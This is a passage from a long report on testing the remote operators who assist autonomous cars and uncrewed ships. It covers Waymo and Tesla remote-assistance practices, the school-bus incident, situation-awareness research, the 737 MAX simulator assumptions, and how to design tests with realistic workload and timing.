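| Aurora | Advise | Carries out a safe manoeuvre | Not disclosed |
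| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Not stated | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another | Moves to or stays in a safe position | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Comes to a safe state | 200 ms |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Finds a place to pull over | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
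| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | Can pull over by itself | 333 ms at worst |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, or drive at up to 10 mph | Not stated | Not disclosed |

Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. In its letter of 26 March 2026, Tesla says an operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph if the car's software grants access. (Elsewhere in the letter, it says the car must be stationary.) The software also checks the connection quality and the car's condition before it accepts commands. The safeguards Tesla gives as examples don't include a check for obstacles in the car's path.

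Waymo's staff cannot drive its cars in this way, but the company has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, to get it off a fast road. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

An operator who can drive the vehicle remotely must also keep track of handovers of control to and from it. Companies whose operators only give advice therefore have fewer modes to test, as well as less need for a fast connection.

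### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time at about 70, as of 17 February 2026. This includes the team that handles collisions and deals with the police. The whole workforce is larger, since keeping 70 people on duty around the clock would take nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays or sickness. About half of the agents work in the Philippines.

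Waymo's fleet was slightly over 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each agent on duty. Waymo says that agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle, although The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* describes them as monitoring the fleet. They wait in a pool, answer a request within seconds and return to the pool. The fleet figure includes cars that are charging or parked, and Waymo treats its actual ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential.

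With this arrangement, nobody has to notice a rare event among dozens of screens. An agent also sees each car for the first time when the car sends a help request, and then has seconds to understand the scene. Waymo adds that its software resolves most requests by itself before the agent replies.

### Crashes with a remote operator driving

Letting remote staff drive has led to crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxi* describes two in Austin, based on reports that Tesla had originally asked NHTSA to redact. In July 2025 a person in the driver's seat asked for help, and a remote operator took over, sped up and drove the car over a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote operator hit a barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Neither car had passengers.

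Walford describes a third crash, in Houston, where a car had stopped on a dead-end street. A remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 mph. According to *Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026), a German news report, the damage was not serious. This was the first time Tesla had listed a remote operator as the driver in a crash report. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), the blogger Motorhead later counted five interventions by remote operators in the crash reports, although these interventions did not necessarily cause the crashes.

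The reported speeds in Houston and at the barricade were within Tesla's limit of 10 mph, which probably reduced the damage but didn't prevent the collisions. None of these accounts establishes mode confusion, since an operator who knows they are driving can still misjudge a kerb on a video screen. The crashes also can't show whether remote driving is more dangerous than remote advice, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

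### A wrong answer about a school bus

The best-documented failure of remote advice appears in preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

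The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the bus was still displaying its stop arms when the car passed. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent answered. Seeing them pass could have misled the agent, but the findings don't include the agent's account.

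Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. In one of Waymo's demonstration videos, a car delays following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it, and the company checks with every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths. But the car in the video could detect the cyclist without the agent's help. The car in Austin could not check the agent's answer in the same way, because to reject it, the car would have needed to know what it was asking the agent.

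The risk from wrong advice is

P(car follows wrong advice) = P(advice is wrong) × P(car accepts it, given that it is wrong)

The second probability has to be estimated from real requests for help, because a car might reject nearly every dangerous command that testers invent for ordinary streets and still accept most wrong answers to its own questions. The agent also sees the scene largely through the car's cameras, so glare or a parked lorry could mislead both the agent and the car.

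Suppose agents answer 1,000 requests, 900 for a path around an obstacle and 100 about signs or signals, and get 2% of each kind wrong. That makes 18 bad paths and two wrong answers about signs or signals. The car detects the danger in 17 of the bad paths but in neither of the wrong answers. It rejects 85% of the bad advice, but two of the three mistakes that get through are about signs or signals, which make up only 10% of requests. A company that reported only the 85% figure would miss that its agents most need testing on signs and signals.

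The agent in Austin may also have misunderstood the car's state. Someone who took the question as a routine request to label an object might not have realised that "No" would set the car moving. The findings don't show whether this happened. A prompt such as "Are the bus's signals on? If you answer no, I will drive past" would make the car's next action clear and take a second or two to read.

### Getting a stopped vehicle moving again

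A vehicle that stops safely without help may still need a person's help to continue. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car braked from 17 mph, hit a student pedestrian and stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Whoever gives that instruction needs to know more than that the car has stopped after a collision, because moving it could injure someone who has fallen near the wheels, while leaving it in the lane could cause another crash.

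Recovery also puts more pressure on staff when many vehicles stop at once. If 70 agents had been on duty during the December power outage, each would have had about 23 stalled cars to handle. At two minutes per car, the last would have waited about 46 minutes. Agents would be tempted to give every car the same instruction, even though some cars might have stopped for a different reason.

On the survey ship, an operator who finds several vessels in their fallback state after a link failure faces the same temptation. Most can safely resume their routes, but one may have stopped because of an onboard fault just before the link failed. That vessel can reject "resume route" only if its software has detected the fault.

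### Testing only the decisions that remain

People who want to remove safety's dependence on the operator's awareness have a reasonable reply to these cases. They argue that testers should stop trying to measure awareness of everything and instead examine the few decisions in which an operator's mistake could still do harm. For each decision, engineers ask whether the vehicle could detect a wrong choice from information it has independently of the operator. If so, they test whether the vehicle refuses the choice, and otherwise they test the operator.

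For a redesigned survey ship, the list might begin like this:

| Decision left to the operator | Can the ship catch a mistake? | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Resume the route after a link failure | Yes, if the danger is a detected boat, a known fault or an instrument in the water | Refusal by the ship, including with failed sensors |
| Say whether floats ahead mark a fishing net | No, because the ship asked after failing to identify them | The operator's answer, and whether they know what the ship will do next |
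| Override a refusal to move | No, because the override exists to defeat the check | Whether the operator knows the reason for the refusal |

Waymo already divides the work in a similar way. It certifies agents separately for each type of request, partly using recordings of real events, and retests them every six months. It also measures the accuracy and speed of their responses. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the training and daily operations and checked that agents were giving advice and not driving. Waymo doesn't publish the agents' scores, so outsiders can't tell how well they do on the questions that a car cannot check.

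The list of decisions also changes as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions involved getting past unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. A test designed in 2022 would therefore now examine mostly the wrong skill, although these percentages don't show whether the total number of requests fell. As software takes over the common problems, operators get less practice and the requests that reach them become more unusual. Some decisions may have to stay on the list whatever the software can do, for instance where the rules require someone ashore to be able to take over a ship.

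A test of the school bus question could use recorded scenes with the bus's signals on, off or partly hidden by traffic. After each answer, the tester would ask the agent what the car will do next. If an agent gives the wrong answer but correctly expects the car to drive on, the agent has misread the bus and probably needs a better picture or more practice. If the agent instead expects the car to wait, the agent has misunderstood the car, and the prompt may need rewriting.

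## Whether correct answers predict correct action in time

In the school bus test, an agent can know what the car will do next and still give it the wrong answer. Assessors who question operators and those who watch them work disagree mainly about how often this happens. If an operator correctly says that the survey ship will leave for harbour in six minutes, a safety assessor still needs to know how likely that operator is to do the right thing before it leaves.

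The nearest published evidence concerns situation awareness in general. Most of it consists of correlations between operators' awareness scores and their performance scores, where 0 means that awareness scores don't help predict performance and 1 means that the two scores rise together in a straight line.

### A weak average with a wide spread

Bakdash and colleagues (2021) collected 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers. The average was 0.26, and individual results could plausibly fall between −0.15 and 0.60. Much of this variation was systematic, but the researchers could not explain it. The papers measured awareness in ten ways, and none of these measures had an average correlation above roughly medium size. The researchers warn that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. A newer pooled analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome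 of situation awareness* (2026), also found a moderate positive link.

In her own meta-analysis of 243 studies, Endsley found a much stronger link. SAGAT, which stops the simulation to ask questions, and SPAM, which asks them while it runs, were equally good at predicting performance, with average correlations of 0.46 and 0.41. She found SAGAT better at detecting differences in awareness, such as those due to training or experience, with a score of 94% against 64% for SPAM.

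Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected to how Endsley had reached these figures. She gave a paper the full score for predicting performance if at least one of its correlations was positive and statistically significant, and she averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so. She reasoned that not all awareness is relevant to all measures of performance. That is surely true, but she used the results to decide which pairs of awareness and performance measures were relevant. In a study with 24 participants, the median, a correlation below about 0.27 could not have entered the average.

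When Bakdash and colleagues took 38 of the 46 papers behind the correlations and included all 241 results reported in detail, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. They also calculated how easily a paper could earn full marks. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41% chance of finding it significant. The median paper reported three correlations, so its chance of at least one success, treating them as independent, was

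1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

or 79%. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers left out another 139 results or mentioned them only as not significant. The reanalysis shares data with the larger meta-analysis, so the two low averages don't independently confirm each other.

Endsley used the same at-least-one rule to compare how well SAGAT and SPAM detect differences, so the gap between 94% and 64% is hard to interpret. SAGAT still has the most evidence supporting it as a measure of awareness, according to *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews.

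### What a correlation of 0.26 means for one operator

Of 100 operators who scored in the better half on the questions, about 58 will also be in the better half on performance if both sets of scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.26. Chance alone would give 50. At a correlation of 0.60, the top of the plausible range, the number would be about 70.

An assessor needs to know how often operators who answer correctly still do the wrong thing. A correlation can hide this, and a ranking of operators is of little use to the assessor. In the invented results below, 100 operators in each of two control rooms face one event and answer one question about it.

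| | Right answer, right action | Right answer, wrong action | Wrong answer, right action | Wrong answer, wrong action | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control room A | 68 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Control room B | 72 | 25 | 0 | 3 | 0.28 |

In room A, operators who answered wrong still acted correctly 60% of the time. Operators who answered wrong in room B never did, so knowing the answer may have been necessary there. The correlation between correct answers and correct action is still almost the same in both rooms, because only three people in room B answered wrong and so the answers there varied little. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that knowledge is unimportant.

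In room A, 12 of the 20 failures came from operators who had answered correctly, as did 25 of the 28 in room B. An assessor who wants to rely on answers should instead ask how often operators failed after answering correctly, which was 15% of the time in room A and 26% in room B.

A correlation across operators may also not hold for one operator from moment to moment, because able operators may both answer and act well without either causing the other. *Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management* (2018) examined both relationships in a simulated task of tracking other vessels from a submarine. Participants with higher SAGAT scores performed better than those with lower scores, but there was no evidence that a change in one participant's score predicted how well that person performed next. A rise in a participant's reported workload did predict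 worse performance.

This result is most awkward for people who favour asking operators questions, because a safety case depends on what an operator knows at the critical moment. But the study only failed to find an effect, and its task was to follow other vessels, not to track an autonomous system's modes.

### Why a question about the mode might do better

Most awareness tests mix questions on many subjects, and only some of the answers bear on any particular action. Suppose a test has five questions whose scores vary equally and are unrelated to each other. If only the mode question is related to the action, with a correlation of 0.60, the correlation between the total score and the action is

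0.60 / √5 ≈ 0.27

which is close to the published average. Real questions overlap, so the dilution would usually be milder.

Endsley's point about relevance is sound here, provided that testers choose which question to pair with which decision before seeing any results. On the survey ship, they would pair "Why is it in that mode?" with the decision whether to raise the instrument, and report the result whatever it was. In the simulator study of the wrong descent mode, the one pilot who identified the mode also responded fastest. This may indicate a stronger link, but one pilot is too few to estimate a rate.

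The link could also be weaker than average. One right-or-wrong answer is a coarse measurement, and a lucky guess invalidates it. The wide spread in published correlations doesn't show that mode questions are at the upper end, because the averages group results by how researchers measured awareness, not by what they asked about.

Correlations also assume a straight-line relationship. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, found a curved one between teams' awareness and their performance. A curved relationship is plausible for mode awareness too. An operator gains a great deal from learning that the ship will leave for harbour, but hardly anything from learning that it will leave in six minutes rather than seven.

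### Does "lost situation awareness" explain anything?

Some critics think the concept of situation awareness has problems that better statistics would not fix. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that the field of human factors relies on everyday ideas presented as science. Their main example is complacency about automation, but they criticize situation awareness on the same grounds. They say such ideas replace one label with another instead of breaking a large notion into measurable parts, that they cannot be proved wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for.

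*Situation Awareness and Team Performance* cites a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps by Hartel, Smith and Prince, who named a lack of situation awareness as the leading causal factor. The inquiry into Watchkeeper WK050 also listed loss of situation awareness as a cause. If investigators infer that the pilot lost situation awareness only from the fact that he cut the engine, they can't use that loss to explain why he cut it. For WK050 there was some separate evidence, including the hard-to-see alert and the unnecessary second abort.

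Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that many experiments support the concept. They argued that it is distinct from performance and open to disproof, and that researchers can measure it through behaviour, bodily signals and self-reports.

On modes, Parasuraman and colleagues have the better case. If an operator says that the ship stopped for traffic, but the ship's log records a link failure as the reason, the operator was wrong whatever happens next. A tester who records the answer separately from the action isn't explaining a failure by renaming it. Questions about mode, reason and next action also meet much of Dekker and Hollnagel's demand for specific concepts, since they break a large notion into parts. But this defence covers only recorded beliefs, so a tester who infers mode confusion from a wrong command alone can still be accused of renaming the failure.

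The two sides would still want different evidence. Dekker and Hollnagel propose to play down inferred states of mind and study characteristics of performance. They would presumably accept a timed record of what operators checked and commanded, but would not treat a high score on questions as proof of safety. Parasuraman and colleagues would accept the answers as evidence of awareness even when performance was poor, because they hold that awareness and performance are distinct. They also claim that awareness helps predict performance. That claim would fail for modes if operators who answered correctly did no better than the rest in events where the right action depends on the mode.

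*Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to a later article by Dekker, defends a third position, that systems rather than people lose situation awareness. The old HOLD label fits this description because the ship's software had the timer but the screen didn't show it.

### When the answer and the action disagree

In a combined test, the tester stages an event and asks the operator about it right after the operator's command, or at the deadline if the operator gives none. The tester marks both the answer and the action right or wrong, counting late actions as wrong, so each event has one of four outcomes.

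| Answer | Action | Likely explanations | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The operator understood the state and used that knowledge, or was lucky | Keep the display and training; repeat the event at a higher workload |
| Right | Wrong | Slow controls, too many other tasks, or doubt about being allowed to act | Improve the controls, reduce the workload or clarify the operator's authority |
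| Wrong | Right | Habit, luck, a prompt, or a rule that happens to suit several modes | Stage the paired event, in which the habit fails, then check the display and training |
| Wrong | Wrong | Mode confusion, or a change that the operator never noticed | Change the display if most operators fail; train those who don't know the rule; reduce the workload if they know it but missed the event |

A test based on questions would wrongly pass operators who answer correctly but act wrongly. A clearer mode label would not help these operators, but the log can help identify what would. A late finish points to poor controls, and a late start with three alarms open on other ships suggests that the operator has too much to do. An operator who starts by calling the survey manager for permission may need written authority to move the ship. The airline crews who hesitated to contradict the controller had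 a similar problem.

An operator who answers wrongly in a test may still act correctly at work by relying on an aid that the test took away. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes anaesthetic teams who rearranged a new heart-surgery monitor before every operation because its standard screens did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. A survey ship operator might similarly write the departure time on a notepad whenever the link fails. If a test blanked the screens and put the notepad out of reach, this operator could get the time wrong but would still warn the harbour on time at sea. The tester should ask how the operator managed the right action before putting it down to luck.

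Hollnagel and Dekker also argue that departing from procedure can be safer than following it when nobody foresaw the situation. The scorer's idea of the right action is a forecast of how the work will go. Someone who knows the job should therefore review each action marked wrong, without seeing the operator's answers, before it counts as a failure.

### An experiment with two labels

Some claims need only one kind of evidence. Questioning operators is enough to show that they can find the reason for a hold on the screen within five seconds, and the ship's log is enough to show that, in 58 of 60 staged holds, they raised the instrument before moving off.

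Evaluators need to check both operators' answers about the mode and their actions before claiming that operators will cope with untested events, because correct actions in a test may have come from habit. They also need both to claim that mode confusion caused a failure and that a new label will fix it. Both are necessary under "delegated" control, where an operator who agrees with the ship's announcement acts the same way as one who never read it.

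It is still unknown whether better answers lead to better actions. Correlations can't settle this, but an experiment could. Testers would randomly assign half of the operators to see the old "HOLD" label and half to see "LINK LOST: HOLDING, RETURN IN 6 MIN" with a running countdown. For ordered holds, both groups would see "HOLD". The controls, training, paired events and everything else would be the same for both groups. Each operator would face several events and rate their workload for each, so testers could compare how the same person acted when right about the ship and when wrong. Some events would include no questions, so testers could check whether asking them changed what operators did.

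If the new label improved both answers and actions, people who favour questioning operators would have the causal evidence they lack. If it improved only the answers, Bakdash's warning would apply to mode displays too, and the effort should go into controls and workload. If it improved only the actions, operators would be following the label as a cue without being able to report the ship's state, and testers would have to rely on behaviour.

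Such an experiment has to be much larger than usual. Bakdash and colleagues note that with 24 participants, a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with true values from −0.08 to 0.65. Suppose that operators act correctly 85% of the time when they know the answer and 60% when they don't, as in control room A, and that knowing the answer causes the difference. Correcting every wrong answer in that room would raise the rate of correct action only from 80% to 85%. Testers would need about 900 events with each label to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

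The old HOLD label is so poor that a difference in correct actions would be easier to detect. If only half of the operators could answer correctly with the old label and 95% could with the new one, correct actions would rise from about 73% to 84%, and about 210 events with each label would be enough to detect the change. Testing the same people repeatedly would require more events, because one person's results tend to be similar.

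## What workload and timing make a test realistic

An operator who watches a single ship for ten minutes, knowing that something is about to happen, will probably notice when the ship stops. Testing more operators this way would only make the result more precise, since they would all have the same advantage. To find out how operators will do on an ordinary shift, testers have to make them about as busy, or about as bored, as they would be on one.

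### Twenty seconds or sixty

A Norwegian experiment suggests that test conditions can change how well operators perform. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 people monitored simulated vessels for five or thirty minutes before something went wrong. They supervised one vessel or three, had 20 or 60 seconds to respond, and sometimes had no decision support system. They performed worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support.

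*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed results from what appears to be the same experiment. The vessels were copies of milliAmpere2, a small passenger ferry built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. A ferry could stop by itself for one approaching boat, but stopping put it in the path of a second boat, which its software could not handle. An operator who saw the ferry slow down and assumed it would avoid a collision was therefore wrong about what it would do next. The table gives the proportion of operators who took over before a collision.

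| Time available | Ferries and other traffic | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | One ferry, fewer than ten boats | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | Three ferries, fifteen boats | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | Either | 100% | 100% |

A tester who allowed 60 seconds would have concluded that neither the warning nor the number of ferries affected whether operators took over in time. These percentages are rough, because only ten sessions in total ended in a collision before the operator took over. The busier condition added other traffic as well as ferries, so the experiment can't show which of the two worsened the results.

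Operators were also more likely to take over in time than to take over adequately. Cheng and colleagues called a takeover adequate only if the ferry was still further from each boat than the combined length of the two vessels, or about 15 metres. According to their statistical model, operators managed this 69% of the time with 60 seconds' warning and 20% of the time with 20 seconds' warning. A test that checked only whether operators took over in time would have passed everyone who had 60 seconds.

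Testers should therefore base the time a test allows on the ship's real operations. They can measure how long the operator had in each recorded encounter, then test both a typical time and the shortest that is reasonably likely. Before a ship has any records, they have to rely on people who know the work. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues use expert knowledge to ask how much time an operator needs to take control of an ocean-going merchant ship safely.

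### Six ships for one operator

*From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes a test at Chalmers University of Technology in which each operator monitored six simulated cargo ships. The test was part of MUNIN, a European project on uncrewed shipping. Each ship's dashboard had nine panels, each with a green, yellow or red flag, so an operator had 54 flags to watch. A separate indicator beside each dashboard showed the ship's mode.

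Four master mariners and a ship's engineer worked through five scenarios over two days, including engine faults, heavy weather and another ship that broke the collision rules. One operator missed an alarm while busy with other tasks. In the collision scenario, the operator tried to solve the problem alone and admitted afterwards, "I called the captain late." Participants complained that some alarms came too late for them to react properly.

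These are useful warnings about what can go wrong, but they don't show that six ships are too many. Man and colleagues did not run the same scenarios with fewer ships, and they observed and interviewed operators without scoring whether they knew each ship's mode. Parts of the software were unfinished and malfunctioned during the trials, adding work that a finished control room might not have. The participants also talked aloud as they worked, which real operators don't have to do.

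No single number of vehicles is right for every control room. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) describe an experiment in which operators could control up to 16 missiles before their performance suffered. This was close to the 17 aircraft that air traffic controllers could handle well in other studies, but some researchers have put the limit for drones lower. In many cases, one person could supervise fewer vehicles when each needed more manual work.

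Testers can set the load more reliably from control room records of alarms, calls and commands. For the survey ship, they might reproduce an ordinary hour and one of the busiest 5% of hours. The other duties have to matter to the operator. An operator who is searching the internet to fill the time can stop as soon as a ship needs attention, but can't so easily end a call with a coastguard officer.

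The busy hours deserve more weight than their number suggests. Suppose that operators know the survey ship's mode after 95% of mode changes when they are free, but after only 70% when they are dealing with another ship, which takes up a quarter of their time. If mode changes came at random, operators would know the mode after

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.70 ≈ 0.89

or 89% of them. But bad weather can disturb the link to the survey ship and set off alarms on the other two ships at the same time. If 60% of mode changes come when the operator is busy, the figure falls to 80%. A test with no other duties would report 95%.

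### The alerts that Boeing's simulator left out

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed soon after take-off in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

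The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing tested pilots' reactions to unintended MCAS activation. In an engineering simulator, Boeing moved the tail as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots could see a cockpit wheel turning with the tail, feel the control column getting heavier and see the nose drop. Boeing assumed that if the movement continued, trained pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser (a tail surface that moves when it shouldn't) and follow the procedure for it, which includes switching off the electric motor that moves the tail.

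In service, the false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft is close to stalling. Other alerts showed that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings differed. Boeing's test had none of these warnings because it reproduced the movement of the tail without the sensor fault that caused it.

Three airline crews encountered the fault, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. On the Lion Air flight before the first crash, the crew countered several nose-down movements, and then the captain switched off the motor. He switched it back on, saw the problem return, switched it off for good and landed safely. The next crew in the same aircraft countered more than 20 movements in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian Airlines crew appear to have switched off the motor, but the flight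 data suggest it was on again about half a minute before impact.

Working from preliminary accident reports, the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. It acknowledged that design, training and previous experience also affect how people respond to a failure. Nobody can tell from the accident flights how the same crews would have responded without the extra alerts. A tester could measure the effect of those alerts by staging the same fault with and without them.

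For the survey ship, testers should cut the simulated link instead of only showing a hold on the screen, so that the camera picture freezes and the radar data goes out of date. If all three of the operator's ships use the same satellite service, they might all stop, and each would raise its own alarms. One might already have been in an ordered hold with an instrument in the water. An operator who can deal with a single stopped ship may not identify which of the three must not move.

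### Hours in which nothing happens

Too little work can also make operators miss a mode change. The National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018) reports on a drone workshop where Mica Endsley said decades of research had found that the more reliable automation is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Amy Pritchett told the same workshop that people are not good monitors.

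Most experiments are too short to test this. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, threats appeared after about ten seconds. Bogg and Birrell's 2026 study is probably the closest recent road study to the Norwegian ferry experiment, but its sessions lasted only 15 minutes, and participants had a decision to make whenever a car stopped.

Veitch and colleagues went further by including 30 minutes of monitoring. The longer wait affected how bored participants were but had only minor effects on their performance, which is mildly reassuring about the first half-hour of a watch. Cheng and colleagues chose 30 minutes because earlier research suggested that people probably lose vigilance after 20 to 30 minutes. The experiment therefore ended at about the time vigilance might start to decline, so it can't show how operators would perform in the fifth hour.

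Short tests also make rare events common. If the survey ship goes into its fallback state once in every 100 hours on watch, a two-hour test with four link failures makes that event 200 times as frequent as it is in real work. Operators soon learn to expect it, so they check the ship more often and are readier to act. The test will therefore probably show fewer missed mode changes than there would be at sea, and possibly more false interventions.

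Testers should have some operators work complete simulated watches, with routine traffic and calls and at most one staged event. The event should sometimes come near the end, and some watches should have none. A few watches should take place at night, because people are usually least alert in the hours before dawn. The operators on those watches should be on their normal night rota, since someone who has stayed up just for the test is tired in a different way.

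Testing over a full eight-hour watch is expensive because each watch produces at most one result. Testers can save money by using full watches only for the events that operators are most likely to miss when bored, such as a survey ship turning for harbour without an alarm. They can test an alarm that sounds until somebody answers it in a shorter session.

### A surprise that works only once

The same event can't surprise an operator twice. In Veitch and colleagues' experiment, every participant first had to respond when the automation handed over control, and later notice a problem without its help. By the second event, they knew that things could go wrong. If only first encounters count, each operator can provide only one result for each kind of event. A small company may employ a dozen operators, but a safety claim needs far more results than that.

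The objection is strongest for events that an operator might meet once in a career. The crews on the 737 MAX had never encountered that fault before, so a second attempt in a simulator would have been little guide to how they would respond to the first. The objection is weaker for events that recur regularly. An operator who works eight-hour shifts and sees a link failure once every 100 hours will have one about every 12 or 13 shifts. For that operator, a link failure a few weeks after the last one is more realistic than a complete surprise.

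Testers can get more than one useful result from each operator by spreading the events over a year of refresher training and by varying their cause. An operator who has already had a link failure in the simulator may still be surprised when a faulty position sensor sends the ship into the same fallback state. A cover story like the one Johnson and Pritchett gave their pilots also helps.

Suppose 8 of 12 operators respond correctly to their first link failure and 11 of 12 to another a month later. The first result better predicts how operators will respond to a rare event. The gap between the two results reflects learning as well as surprise, because operators also learn from the first failure what to do.

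Testers can't completely stop operators from expecting an emergency, because people know that simulators are used to practise them. Operators will therefore probably do slightly better in a staged surprise than in a real one. If they still fail, the testers can be fairly sure there is a problem.

### Broken links and changes of watch

A simulated link with the right average quality can still behave unlike the real one. Suppose the survey ship's link works 99% of the time, so it is down for 36 seconds in an average hour. If it fails 36 times for one second each, the ship stays in route-following and the operator sees a flickering picture. If it fails once for 36 seconds, the ship exceeds its 30-second limit and enters its fallback state. Testers who set only the average could run either test without noticing that they had changed the ship's behaviour.

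It is better to test with recordings of the link from the area where the ship will work, including the delays, which leave the operator less time to respond. The worst recordings are worth using even if they are rare, because a short interruption can trigger a mode change that nobody sees. Testers should also include many dropouts of less than 30 seconds, because operators who have sat through 20 harmless ones may not look closely at the next.

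A change of watch can leave an operator with a mode that somebody else chose. The master's thesis *Situational awareness preparation in maritime navigational watch handover* reports interviews with six ships' navigators, who differed in how long and in what way they prepared before taking over a watch. Six interviews can't show whether those who prepared more quickly made more mistakes, but they suggest that a test shouldn't give everybody the same careful briefing.

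For the survey ship, the outgoing operator could order a hold and lower the instrument ten minutes before leaving. The new operator would then get the control room's usual handover, including its notes and interruptions. Soon afterwards, the survey manager would ask the new operator to finish the line. If several operators press "resume route" with the instrument still down, both the handover procedure and the display need attention.

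### Operators like those who will do the job

The Norwegian experiment compared 16 professional navigators with 16 people who regularly played video games. Both groups had useful skills, and neither did better overall. However, with groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Steering a small ferry clear of two boats also uses only part of what a ship's operator has to know, so the result doesn't justify recruiting whoever is available for tests.

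Test results can also mislead if the participants are more skilled than ordinary operators. HeraldNet's report on the NTSB's recommendations after the 737 MAX crashes includes a suggestion that tests use regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots. People who helped design the survey ship should not take its test, because they are likely to know the ten-minute timer better than an ordinary operator would.

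Participants in the Chalmers trials had about two hours to get used to the control room, including an hour's practice. Operators with so little training might fail because the system is unfamiliar. Testers should give operators the training the company will provide, with no extra practice on the staged events. Some operators should take the test several months later, when they have had time to forget the rules they rarely use.

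Training also affects how far operators trust advice from the software. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which an automated aid helped people find faults but was occasionally wrong. About half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. A test in which the decision support always works would therefore overstate how well both the software and the operator perform, so the support should be missing in some scenarios and wrong in others.

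### Checking the workload against real shifts

Even a test based on careful records may be easier than the job. Testers can check this by measuring workload the same way during the test and on real shifts.

The NASA Task Load Index, the questionnaire that Wang and colleagues used, has six scales from 0 to 100. They cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did, with higher scores for worse performance. In the original version, people also compare the scales two at a time and choose which contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times someone chooses a scale becomes its weight w. With r for each rating, the total is

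workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Suppose an operator rates a busy hour like this:

| Scale | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 4 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The weighted score is 980 / 15, or about 65. Many researchers use an unweighted average instead, which here would be about 52. Either version will do, but if testers used one in the simulator and the other in the control room, the scores would differ even if the workload were the same.

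Operators fill in the questionnaire afterwards, so one rating for a whole watch can hide the two minutes in which three ships stopped. A secondary task can detect such peaks in workload. The tester gives the operator a small extra job, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, and measures how quickly and how often they do it. Slow or missing responses suggest that the main work has left little attention to spare.

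An artificial extra task would be unwelcome on a real shift and could distract the operator from the ship. It is safer to time something operators already do, such as acknowledging routine position reports. The control room's log can record these response times on real shifts and in the simulator without adding work. The instructions must give the reports the same priority in both settings, because an operator who thinks they are unimportant will answer slowly even when there is little to do.

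These invented figures compare busy hours on real shifts with two versions of a test:

| | Real shifts | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms and calls per hour | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Minutes per hour spent on the other two ships | 33 | 20 | 32 |
| Workload rating | 65 | 48 | 62 |
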